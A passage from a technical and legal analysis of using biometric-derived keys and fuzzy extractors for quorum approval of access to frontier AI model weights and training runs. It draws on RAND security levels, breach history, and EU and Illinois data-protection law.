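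RAND offers these levels as benchmarks, not a standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, including whether a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. In a later report, RAND extended the levels to algorithmic insights, which an approval key would do little to protect because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A later list of controls from RAND again combines encrypting the weights with restricting access by role.

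*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level. It requires two people to authorise operations on the weights. A company can enforce this by splitting a secret so that neither person has all of it, or with software that waits for both approvals. Each person's derived key could unlock their part of the secret or sign their approval.

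According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company has more than 100 controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers and don't cover the people best placed to misuse an approval. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the company's policy, which excludes insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

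OpenAI also describes a different kind of approval, in which it may clear a model for continued development, internal use or deployment if the remaining risks are acceptable. It records why the risks are acceptable and when that judgement might stop holding. OpenAI designed the framework that describes this approval to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A derived key could sign such a decision but would have nothing to decrypt.

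### The argument in five premises

The case for giving approvers derived keys depends on five premises:

1. The key is strong enough to resist guessing.
2. Only a willing approver can produce it.
3. The action cannot go ahead without it.
4. No recovery or re-enrolment route is weaker.
5. It adds something to a hardware-held key that a match on the device unlocks.

A gate that met every condition except the last would be secure but pointless, because an ordinary security device would do as well.

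### Strength and willingness

RAND suggests at least 60 bits of entropy for passwords at SL2 and at least 128 bits for passwords and keys at SL4. The best published iris estimate, 105 bits, exceeds the SL2 minimum but not the SL4 one. The two recommended FiveEyes settings have 50 and 65 bits, so only the second meets the SL2 minimum. Adding the 22-bit password that the FiveEyes team suggests would raise 105 bits to 127, one bit short of the SL4 minimum, but only if an attacker had to guess the iris and the password together.

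These estimates also assume that the attacker has no image of the approver's iris, an assumption that is least safe for the people most likely to be approvers. RAND wants a key executive, such as the chief information security officer, to be among the people who approve copying the weights. Photographs and videos of such executives are often public, which makes face-derived keys a poor choice. A usable iris image is harder to get, particularly if the system works in infrared light.

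Requiring several approvers adds little strength if an attacker can test guesses at each key separately. Guessing three 50-bit keys one after another takes three times as long as guessing one, so the two extra keys add only 1.6 bits.

The premise that the approver must be willing is false as stated, because an attacker can get the key through fake biometrics, injected readings, a compromised laptop or coercion. RAND's list of ways to steal weights also includes bribery, extortion and placing a trained agent in a job at the company. RAND's remedies include background checks, screening every six months for people with access and, at SL5, bodyguards and counterintelligence support. These measures protect the approver, which a fuzzy extractor can't do. The weaker claim that producing the key requires the approver's body, or a good enough copy of it, is easier to defend.

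### Whether the action can go ahead without the key

Encryption can make stored weights unreadable without a derived key. The company would encrypt the weights under a random key, then encrypt that key under the approvers' derived keys. A thief who took the disk would have to guess the approvers' readings or break the cipher.

Encrypting the weights with a derived key protects only the copies encrypted that way. RAND points out that attackers can still steal the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, researchers may make untracked copies inside the company's network, although the same encryption rules apply to those copies. The protection also ends when the approvers open the file, because the computer that decrypts the weights then has an unencrypted copy that the derived key no longer controls.

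Weights loaded for use are much harder to protect. A model that serves customers runs day and night on many machines, each of which needs the decrypted weights. Whenever a server restarted, the company would have to get fresh readings from the approvers, even at night, or let a machine keep the key. Any practical service would let the machine keep it, and an intruder who controlled that machine could take the weights without involving an approver.

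RAND and Thiergart et al. therefore propose other ways to protect loaded weights. The chip decrypts them and runs only code that the company has reviewed and signed, while the hardware limits how much data can leave. In one of RAND's examples, an interface returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, no matter who approved the access. Copying a one-terabyte model through it would take about 285 years. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole, but copying even a tenth of the model would take about 28 years.

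Starting a training run usually involves no secret that the approvers could unlock. Their approval is a signed record, which the scheduling software checks before it assigns chips to the run. The record would have to identify the code, data and amount of computing, because an approval of "the next run" could cover almost anything. A derived key could sign the record, but the signature would have the same effect as one from a security key. Whoever controlled the scheduler could start the run without either signature. RAND similarly warns that two-person approval of changes to sensitive code is useful only if nobody can force a change through or edit the files directly.

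Requiring signed code could make a training approval harder to bypass. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, training takes place inside isolated systems that run only tested and signed code. A company could withhold the final signature on a training program until the approvers had agreed. The hardware would enforce this by rejecting unsigned code, regardless of how the approvers had made their keys.

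Further training of an existing model is a partial exception, because it starts from weights that the company may have encrypted. The approvers' keys could decrypt the starting copy, but the run would then continue without the keys, and every checkpoint it saved would be a new set of weights to protect.

### How many people must approve

Requiring several people protects against one careless, dishonest or coerced approver, but it also gives an honest approval more chances to fail. Take an iris system with a true accept rate of 92 per cent, the rate that accompanies the 105-bit estimate. Suppose that each approver tries once and that failures are independent. If all three of three approvers must succeed, the probability is

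0.92³ ≈ 0.78

If any three of five are enough, the approval fails only when at least three of the five readings fail. The probability of success is then

1 − (10 × 0.08³ × 0.92² + 5 × 0.08⁴ × 0.92 + 0.08⁵) ≈ 0.995

The 50-bit FiveEyes setting has a 45 per cent accept rate, so the same two rules would succeed only 9 and 41 per cent of the time, respectively.

Second attempts help if failures are independent. With two attempts each at 92 per cent, all three approvers would succeed 98 per cent of the time. But some people's irises may scan badly every time. Suppose 8 per cent of people always fail and everyone else always succeeds. A company that needs all three of its approvers would then have a 22 per cent chance of picking at least one who can never approve anything. Testing their enrolments should reveal the problem.

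Approvers are also sometimes asleep, ill or on a plane. If each is available 90 per cent of the time, a single attempt succeeds 57 per cent of the time when all three of three approvers are required, and 96 per cent of the time when any three of five are enough.

A looser rule also gives attackers more choice. The next table adds two invented figures to the 92 per cent accept rate. Within a year, each approver has a 5 per cent chance of permanently losing access and a separate 5 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control. The company doesn't replace anyone during the year.

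| Approvers needed | Single attempts succeed | Too few approvers left | Attacker controls enough approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 85% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
| 2 of 3 | 98% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 140 |
| 3 of 3 | 78% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.5% | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |

Requiring three of five approvers instead of three of three makes a permanent lockout more than 100 times less likely, but a takeover about nine times more likely. The real risk of a takeover is probably higher than the calculated risk under every rule, because an attacker who targets one approver is likely to target the others.

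Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's warning that a two-person rule carries risks when public safety requires an immediate response. For an AI company, this is a reason to require a quorum to start a training run or release a model, but to let one person stop either.

### Injury, departure and lost access

Some approvers will lose the ability to produce their keys. Eye injury or surgery can change an iris reading, a company can lose a helper string, and people die or leave. The consequences depend on whether the key signs approvals or decrypts weights.

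If the derived key signs approvals, the company can remove the person's public key from its list and add a new one after a supervised enrolment, without losing any data. But anyone who can edit the list can add their own key and approve whatever they like. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous action it controls.

If the key decrypts model weights, losing it can mean losing the weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, so companies have a strong incentive to keep a spare key. A thief would then need only the spare. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no alternative access or key retrieval, even if this means losing the data forever.

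A quorum is a compromise between these extremes. If opening the file takes three of five approvers, any three who remain can open it and enrol a replacement for the missing one. If the company always did this within a month, the chance of a permanent lockout in a year would fall from 1 in 860 to roughly 1 in 100,000. This is still a recovery route, but it takes as many approvers as an ordinary approval, so it is no weaker than the gate. The three would also have to check that they were enrolling the right person.

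A fallback for failed scans is harder to justify. NIST requires a non-biometric alternative. If that alternative is a PIN, an attacker can ignore the iris and guess the PIN. If it is a random key in a security device, it is stronger than the iris key, and the company could use it every time instead.

When an approver leaves, a company can collect and wipe their security key. If the key is derived from the approver's iris, the company instead has to split the secret again among the remaining approvers and destroy the old records, including those in backups. Otherwise, enough former approvers could together open an old encrypted copy of the weights. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key protects the copies the company still controls, but not a copy somebody has already taken.

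### Compared with a key held in hardware

A random key that a device unlocks after a biometric match can have 128 bits of entropy or more. The device can also limit failed attempts and attest that the key has never left the chip. A derived key has none of these advantages by itself.

A key derived from the approver's fingerprint isn't stored between uses, so even a well-equipped laboratory would find no key to extract during that time. The approver can produce the key again if a device breaks, and a colleague's fingerprint can't produce it.

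RAND's idea of independent security layers is a good way to judge how much protection a derived key would add. RAND recommends two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed. A derived key would still protect the weights from a thief who had stolen the encrypted files and broken the security chips, because the thief would lack the approvers' irises. But it would fail against an intruder who controlled the computer that takes the iris readings, so it helps mainly with data in storage.

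A derived key also suits only rare actions. At SL2, RAND expects staff to use a hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last use. A security key needs only a touch. FiveEyes takes about nine seconds, which is tolerable for releasing a model but too slow for everyday work.

The most secure sites might have nowhere to put the scanner. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues places all equipment with access to the weights in shielded rooms and bans wireless devices and collaboration equipment, including cameras, from those rooms. A dedicated iris scanner might not count as collaboration equipment, but somebody would have to decide. The company could instead put the scanner in the double-door entrance, where the draft already requires multi-factor authentication, but it would then control entry to the room and have no connection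 to the decryption key.

### A site that will not rely on trusted hardware

Derived keys make most sense where people don't trust security chips, and there are good reasons not to. In 2024, RAND considered protected computing on AI chips promising but not ready for production, and noted that existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, including that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial security claims exclude physical attacks.

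Suppose a company keeps an offline archive of its weights, which people need to open only a few times a year. Three of five approvers travel to an isolated computer, where each scans an iris under supervision and enters a long random passphrase. Between visits, nothing at the site can decrypt the archive. A low accept rate is only an inconvenience, because the approvers can try again. They still have to trust the computer and the scanner during the visit.

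Instead of using irises, the company could give each approver a share of a random key on paper. Each share could be as strong as the company liked, and nobody could work it out from a photograph of the approver. But whoever finds or borrows the paper can use it. With an iris also required, a stolen or borrowed passphrase would not be enough, which is a modest gain.

A published design comes close to this combination. The Multi-Factor Key Derivation Function, or MFKDF, turns several kinds of login evidence, called factors, into one key on the user's own computer. In *Wrangling Entropy*, Roberts, Nair and Song (2025) describe a second version, MFKDF2, in which one of the factors can be a biometric reading processed by a fuzzy extractor. They present it as a work in progress. In outline, it works like this:

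1. The software picks a random secret and splits it into shares, a chosen number of which are enough to recover it.
2. It turns each factor into a fixed value. For a biometric, the fuzzy extractor's key supplies this value.
3. It combines each value with its own random salt and uses the result to encrypt one share.
4. It stores the encrypted shares, the salts and the fuzzy extractor's helper string, all of which can be public.
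5. Later, enough correct factors decrypt enough shares to recover the secret, from which the software computes a 256-bit key.

The splitting uses a polynomial, as a fuzzy vault does, but without decoy points. To let any three of five shares recover the secret, the software picks a random quadratic curve whose value at zero is the secret and makes each share a different point on the curve. Any three shares determine the curve and therefore the secret, but two give no information about it.

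The first version of MFKDF, which Nair and Song published in 2023, had serious flaws. Roberts and colleagues report that Scarlata, Backendal and Haller showed in 2024 that it leaked information over repeated uses. An attacker who could alter the stored data could also trick users into weakening their own protection. After a user replaced a compromised factor, the old one could still recover its share, and a former approver's iris might do the same. MFKDF2 makes new shares after each recovery and uses the derived key to detect changes to the stored data.

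The new security proofs do not cover an attacker who controls the software on the user's computer, and Roberts and colleagues say such an attacker could get the key immediately. They designed MFKDF2 to combine one user's factors, so five approvers could use it only if they all entered their factors into one trusted computer, as they might at the archive, or if somebody designed a further protocol for them.

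The final key is 256 bits long, but its strength depends on the factors used to derive it. MFKDF2 aims to make an attacker guess all the factors at once, but some fuzzy extractors would defeat that aim. FiveEyes stores lockers that show whether a guess has opened them, so an attacker could guess the iris factor separately. With a 50-bit iris key and a 60-bit passphrase, the combined strength would be about 60 bits instead of 110.

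*Efficient cross-domain multi-factor authentication* also combines a fuzzy extractor with other factors, but its scheme relies on a trusted cloud server to certify the rest of the system. A site's operators might accept this if they distrusted their chips, but probably not if they distrusted their administrators.

Roberts and colleagues include a second biometric option because modern phones and laptops don't give other software the raw reading. With this option, the device's protected hardware creates a random secret and releases it after a match. An ordinary phone can then supply a biometric factor for MFKDF2, but only by using the trusted hardware that the archive's owners wanted to avoid. A site that wanted the fuzzy extractor instead would have to buy its own scanner and find a way to trust it.

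## What an operator identity system keeps about its approvers

A company with an approval rule has to keep a list of its approvers. For each person, a system built on derived keys would hold a name, either a public key or an encrypted share of a secret, a helper string, and a log of past approvals. Using random keys in security devices would remove the need for the helper string, but the company would still need the other records.

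Theft of the list would be dangerous even if every sketch on it were secure. It names the people who can release the weights, and the quorum rule shows how many of them an attacker would have to bribe, threaten or impersonate. With only five people on the list, an attacker has reason to spend months on each, whereas someone in a database of millions may never attract an attacker's attention. The company can appoint new approvers after a theft, but the old ones can't change their irises, and their faces may also unlock their phones or bank accounts.

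Filing the records under random numbers and keeping the names elsewhere makes the list less useful to a thief. However, the thief may still be able to identify approvers by matching some kinds of record to photographs of named staff.

### The fingerprints stolen from the US government

The best-documented theft of this kind was from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, which held records of background investigations into people with sensitive jobs. According to OPM (2015), the thieves took Social Security numbers and other sensitive information about 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, according to a breakdown quoted by CHDS, a US homeland-security centre. The other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. Some records also included what investigators had learned in interviews. OPM also reported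 a separate theft of personnel data, including home addresses, on 4.2 million current and former employees. The Washington Times (2015) named Chinese hackers as the suspects.

In July 2015, OPM said that about 1.1 million of the investigation records included fingerprints. More than two months later, in September, it raised the figure to 5.6 million, about a quarter of the people affected, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed.

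OPM said federal experts thought the ability to misuse the fingerprints was limited, but could change as technology evolved. A working group that included the FBI and the Defense Department would study possible misuse, and the government would tell people if new ways to misuse the fingerprints appeared. Everyone affected and their minor children could also get identity-theft protection, which can help someone whose Social Security number a criminal has used but can't replace a fingerprint.

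A fuzzy extractor would not have suited OPM's purpose, because background investigators compare fingerprints with police files, and a sketch only helps to check one claimed identity. An approval system doesn't need to search police files, so it can discard the original images. The company might still want to keep them to re-enrol approvers after changing the sensor or algorithm. That would recreate OPM's problem on a small scale, particularly if copies remained in an archive that nobody checked.

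### Whether a sketch is biometric data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies.

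A sketch clearly meets the first condition, since software computes it from a face or an iris. The second is less clear. The company stores the sketch to confirm an approver's identity when a new reading arrives, but nobody can read a name from it, and a good sketch leaves the original reading infeasible to guess. There is no known court ruling on secure sketches, but a regulator would probably treat them as biometric data because they are meant to confirm identity.

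A draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, supports the same conclusion. It treats an encrypted template as biometric data that needs an exception, even when only the person concerned has the key. If the law covers a template encrypted under the person's own key, it probably also covers a sketch that anyone with a close biometric reading can use.

The system must take a fresh reading of the approver at enrolment and at every approval, and that reading is biometric data whatever the company stores afterwards. So a company can't avoid the GDPR's Article 9 by keeping only a sketch, although a better sketch would help it meet the regulation's separate duty to protect the data it holds.

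### Why an employee's consent is weak

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, but people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020* on consent that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

An approver's consent to an iris scan is doubtful if refusing means losing the role, even if the approver is a senior executive with more bargaining power than most staff. The company could make consent more credible by offering an equally good alternative, such as a random key in a security device, but that would weaken the case for scanning anyone's iris.

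Withdrawal is also a problem when the derived key decrypts weights, because the company would have to delete the approver's helper string. If too many approvers withdrew before the company enrolled replacements, it would lose the weights.

Another exception covers duties and rights under employment law, but only where EU or national law, or a collective agreement, authorises the processing. French law, for example, lets employers use biometrics to control access to workplaces, devices and work applications if they follow a model regulation that the national authority, CNIL, issued in 2019. The employer has to show why it needs biometrics and why it needs the kind of storage it has chosen. Controlling access to a system that holds frontier model weights could plausibly qualify, but the company would have to explain why badges and security keys were not enough.

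### Where the authorities want templates kept

CNIL's rules favour templates that stay with the employee, for example on a badge. The next choice is a central store in which each template is unusable without a secret that only the employee has. A central store that the employer can use alone requires special justification.

The EDPB reached a similar result in *Opinion 11/2024*, on face recognition for airline passengers. It found that two of the four arrangements it considered could be compatible with the GDPR's rules on security and data protection by design. In one, the template stays on the passenger's device. In the other, the airport keeps an encrypted template and only the passenger has the key. It rejected the other two, which were central stores controlled by the airport or an airline. The opinion concerned travellers who had agreed to take part, so it doesn't settle what an employer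 may do, but the security reasoning applies equally to staff.

A plain sketch in a company's database falls between these arrangements. Unlike a template, it doesn't let the company read the approver's iris directly. But the approver has no separate secret, so anyone with the sketch and a good enough image of the iris can recover the enrolled reading. Masking the sketch with a random key on the approver's smart card, as in the scheme Wang and colleagues analysed, would bring the system much closer to what the authorities recommend.

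### When somebody else holds the records

A company might also pay a cloud provider to store its sketches, labelled with random numbers. A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court governs whether the provider would then be handling personal data.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form without telling the people concerned that Deloitte would receive them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if pseudonymisation really prevents that recipient from identifying the people. But the agency still had to inform people about the transfer, because that duty depends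 on whether the party collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

The judgment interprets the data-protection regulation for EU institutions. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so the court's reasoning also matters for private companies.

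The records are therefore personal data for an AI company that knows whose sketch is whose, and the company must tell its approvers who will receive them. The provider could argue that it can't identify anyone. That argument would be weak if the provider could test a face sketch against staff photographs, and stronger if the sketch were masked with a key on the approver's card. The judgment was about written comments, so a court would still have to decide how it applies to biometric records.

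### The proposed exception for biometric verification

The European Commission proposed a more direct route in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A new exception in Article 9 would allow biometric verification when the data or the means of verification are under the person's sole control. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, welcomed the idea (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they also asked the Commission to clarify that companies should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. The digital-rights group EDRi (2025) objected that the proposal lets companies use biometric data when they say it stays under the person's control. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the package as a whole weakens employees'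 data rights.

The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft partly answers EDRi's objection by defining sole control. The person must be able to decide when and how the data is used, and the company must be technically unable to read it in decrypted form, even during enrolment. The draft gives two examples, which match those the EDPB accepted for airports. The template can be stored on the person's own device, or the company can store it encrypted if only the person holds the key or "equivalent means".

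An approver's iris can count as such an equivalent means only if the company has no technical ability to copy it. Supporters of fuzzy extractors could argue that the iris qualifies because the sketch is useless without it, but the company's scanner captures the iris at every approval. If the scanner passes the reading to an ordinary company computer, the company can copy it, so the system would fail the test however secure the sketch was. A scanner that computed the key inside protected hardware would have a better chance of passing.

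Under the draft, companies should also prefer non-biometric methods where possible and choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. A company would therefore have to show what an iris scan adds to a security key. Its best answer would be that a security key doesn't identify the person using it.

None of this is law yet, and the May wording could still change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) says the agreed text adds safeguards to the biometric exception, and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against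 the text, and the European Parliament expects to have its own position in February. Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can start only after that.

The package would also change the rules for reporting a theft. At present, a company must report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the June draft described in the Council of the EU's note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a company would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. A company that trusted a high estimate of its sketches' strength might decide that their theft was not a high risk. That would be a poor judgement for a list of approvers, because the names alone make those people targets.

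### Illinois and data derived from the body

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is unusually strict. It protects "biometric identifiers", which include iris scans, fingerprints and scans of face geometry, as well as any information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company has converted or stored it. A sketch labelled with an approver's name seems to fit the second category easily.

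US courts have disagreed over data computed from photographs. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois let a lawsuit over face templates go ahead, rejecting the argument that the law could not cover templates made from photographs. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a man who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded pictures of him. To look for matching users, Facebook had turned the faces in uploaded pictures into strings of numbers called face signatures. The court held that the law did not cover these signatures because the evidence showed they could not identify anyone.

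*Zellmer* would give a company only weak support for arguing that a secure sketch identifies nobody. Facebook did not keep the signatures of people it failed to match, whereas an approval system keeps each sketch for years to recognise a particular employee.

Read literally, the Illinois law might cover an approver's public key. In a sketch-based extractor, the signing key is derived from the iris reading and the public key from the signing key, so the public key is information based on an iris scan and used to identify someone. With sample-then-lock, the key is random and the iris only unlocks it, so the public key does not depend on the iris. No known case has depended on this difference, but it is a reason to prefer a random key.

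Illinois treats employee consent differently from the EU. A company must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may, however, make signing the release a condition of employment. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

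People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are greater. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Five approvers who sued over unlawful collection would therefore get at most $25,000 in fixed damages. That sum is trivial for a frontier AI company, so the law protects a handful of approvers far less than it protects a workforce of thousands.

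### Logging who checked a result

European law sometimes requires a company to record who made a decision. Remote biometric identification systems identify people without their active involvement, for example by searching camera footage for faces. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt. Article 12 requires the system's logs to record who those people were, along with the time of use, the database searched and the input that led to the match.

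These duties don't apply to the approval of a model release or a training run. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as an approver's iris check. But the rules are a useful precedent because they combine a two-person requirement with a duty to record who the two people were.

Companies have more time to comply than the Act originally gave them. Parliament approved amendments in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

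The logging duty conflicts little in practice with data minimisation, the GDPR rule that organisations may process only the personal data they need, because a log can identify a verifier by name or staff number without containing biometric data. An approval log could likewise store the action, the approver's staff number, the signature and the public key. Investigators could then check the signature years later, even after the company had destroyed the approver's helper string. BIND can't separate checking from biometric storage so easily, because its identity provider needs the person's stored template to check a token.

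The main risk is that a company will log too much. A photograph of the approver at each approval would be persuasive evidence in a dispute, but after a few years the log would hold dozens of pictures of each approver and give a thief more than the sketches would. A match score or a record of failed scans could also reveal an eye injury or illness. Even without these records, the log shows who approves what and how often, so the names need protection. The company could keep staff numbers in the log and the matching names in a separate system with fewer users.

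### What one breach would expose

The storage choices differ both in how much one theft exposes and in what the thief still needs.

| Storage | What one theft can expose | What the thief still needs to impersonate an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Template on each approver's device | One template, if the thief also breaks into the protected hardware | A way to present the reading |
| Sketch on each approver's card | One sketch | A close reading, or enough guesses |
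| Masked sketches at the company, keys on cards | All the masked sketches | The approver's card, then a close reading or enough guesses |
| Central store of sketches | All the sketches | A close reading, or enough guesses |
| Central store of hashed samples | All the hashes | A close reading, or enough guesses |
| Central store of templates | All the templates | A way to present the reading |

People mislay cards and phones, so the first two choices expose records more often than a central database does, but rarely several at once. Suppose each of five approvers has a 5 per cent chance of losing a card in a year, and a central database has a 2 per cent chance of a breach. The cards then expose an average of 0.25 sketches a year and the database only 0.1. But if three approvers can release the weights, the yearly chance of exposing at least three sketches is about 1 in 860 with cards and 1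 in 50 with the database. These probabilities are invented, and a targeted thief could steal several cards, but the example shows why a small group with a quorum has more reason to avoid a central store than an ordinary consumer service.

A central store of sketches can also leak without a breach of the server. *Revisiting Fuzzy Signatures* (Katsumata, Matsuda and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which people authenticate at shared terminals in places such as shops or banks. When somebody claims an identity, the terminal downloads the helper string for that identity. An attacker who controls one terminal can therefore collect all the helper strings by claiming each identity in turn. The paper concludes that a fuzzy extractor makes a leak less harmful but more likely than a central store of templates does.

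How far this applies to approvers depends on how many terminals they use. If they approve actions from laptops around the world, any of those laptops could request the whole set of sketches, but if they all use one scanner in a guarded room, only that terminal needs protection. Storing each sketch on its owner's card also solves the problem, because no terminal requests it from a server.

Katsumata and colleagues propose a fuzzy signature, which uses the biometric reading directly as the signing key. The terminal signs with a fresh reading and needs no helper string. The server checks the signature against a verification key that never leaves the server. That key still depends on the person's biometrics, so a server breach remains a risk.

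Their tests used the vein patterns in four fingers of one hand, and each signature took a few milliseconds. They estimated 112 bits of security with about 5 per cent of genuine attempts failing, a failure rate close to NIST's recommended limit. False matches at that level are too rare to observe, so they extrapolated from the closest matches in their data using extreme value analysis, a statistical method for rare events. The estimate is open to much the same doubts as the 105-bit figure for irises, and it falls short of the 128 bits that RAND suggests at SL4.

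### A cloud database of hashed faces

The JPMorganChase design in *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* is meant for a central database that may leak. Bienstock and colleagues designed it with face payments in mind, where customers bring no card and give no name. The system stores hashed samples of each face with the person's identity. At a later visit, it hashes samples from the same positions and looks up the results. If enough of them match one person's stored hashes, it returns that person's name.

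The threat model assumes that an attacker may obtain the database but that the scanners are trustworthy. The scanners must check for fakes, resist tampering, send data over an encrypted connection and delete it immediately. In an approval system, this model doesn't cover attacks through an approver's compromised laptop.

In the formal definition, the system is secure if, for every enrolled person i,

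H_HILL(W_i | pp, pub₁, …, pub_N) ≥ λ

Here W_i is the person's reading, pp is the public settings, pub₁ to pub_N are the records of all N people, and λ is the required number of bits. H_HILL is a computational form of min-entropy. The condition means that no attacker with realistic computing power can distinguish the real reading, seen alongside the database, from one that truly has λ bits of min-entropy left. This limits how easily an attacker can guess the reading, but it doesn't guarantee that every property of the face stays hidden or that two companies' records of the same person are unlinkable.

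The proof assumes that every sample has at least λ bits of min-entropy and that the hash function behaves like a random function. It replaces a single hash with an ideal test that reveals only whether a guess is right, then treats the rest of the database as independent of that sample. But the system takes 250,000 samples of up to 110 bits from the same 4,096 bits. With 110-bit samples, each bit appears in about 6,700 samples on average. The conclusion is plausible, but a complete proof would have to account for all of a person's overlapping samples together.

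On the team's synthetic faces, the estimated min-entropy of the weakest sample rises with the sample's length:

| Bits per sample | Weakest sample | Average sample |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47.3 bits | 52.4 bits |
| 96 | 65.5 bits | 72.9 bits |
| 110 | 74.3 bits | 80.9 bits |

When each person's two pictures had similar facial expressions, Bienstock and colleagues found very low error rates even with 100,000 people enrolled, and longer samples increased only false rejections. When expressions varied, the best settings produced up to about 1.5 times as many errors as unprotected matching, which was also inaccurate on those pictures.

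The system is fast and compact enough for approvals. Each person's record takes about 9 megabytes, and a lookup takes less than a second with up to 10,000 people enrolled. The design also lets people revoke an enrolment, so nobody can use the old record even if it leaked.

Its main advantage is that it can find one person among many without being told a name, which is of little use to a company with five approvers. The lookup also requires the same sample to always produce the same hash, so the system can't use a different salt for each person, and a thief can check each guess against everybody at once. With 100,000 people enrolled, this could reduce the effort of matching any one person by up to 16.6 bits, from 74.3 to 57.7. With five approvers, the reduction is at most 2.3 bits.

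Searching a whole database for a face may also fall outside the proposed European exception. The May draft defines verification as a one-to-one comparison that confirms a claimed identity, and treats a search of many people's records as identification, which the exception doesn't cover. If approvers entered their names first, the company could use an ordinary fuzzy extractor with a separate salt in each record.
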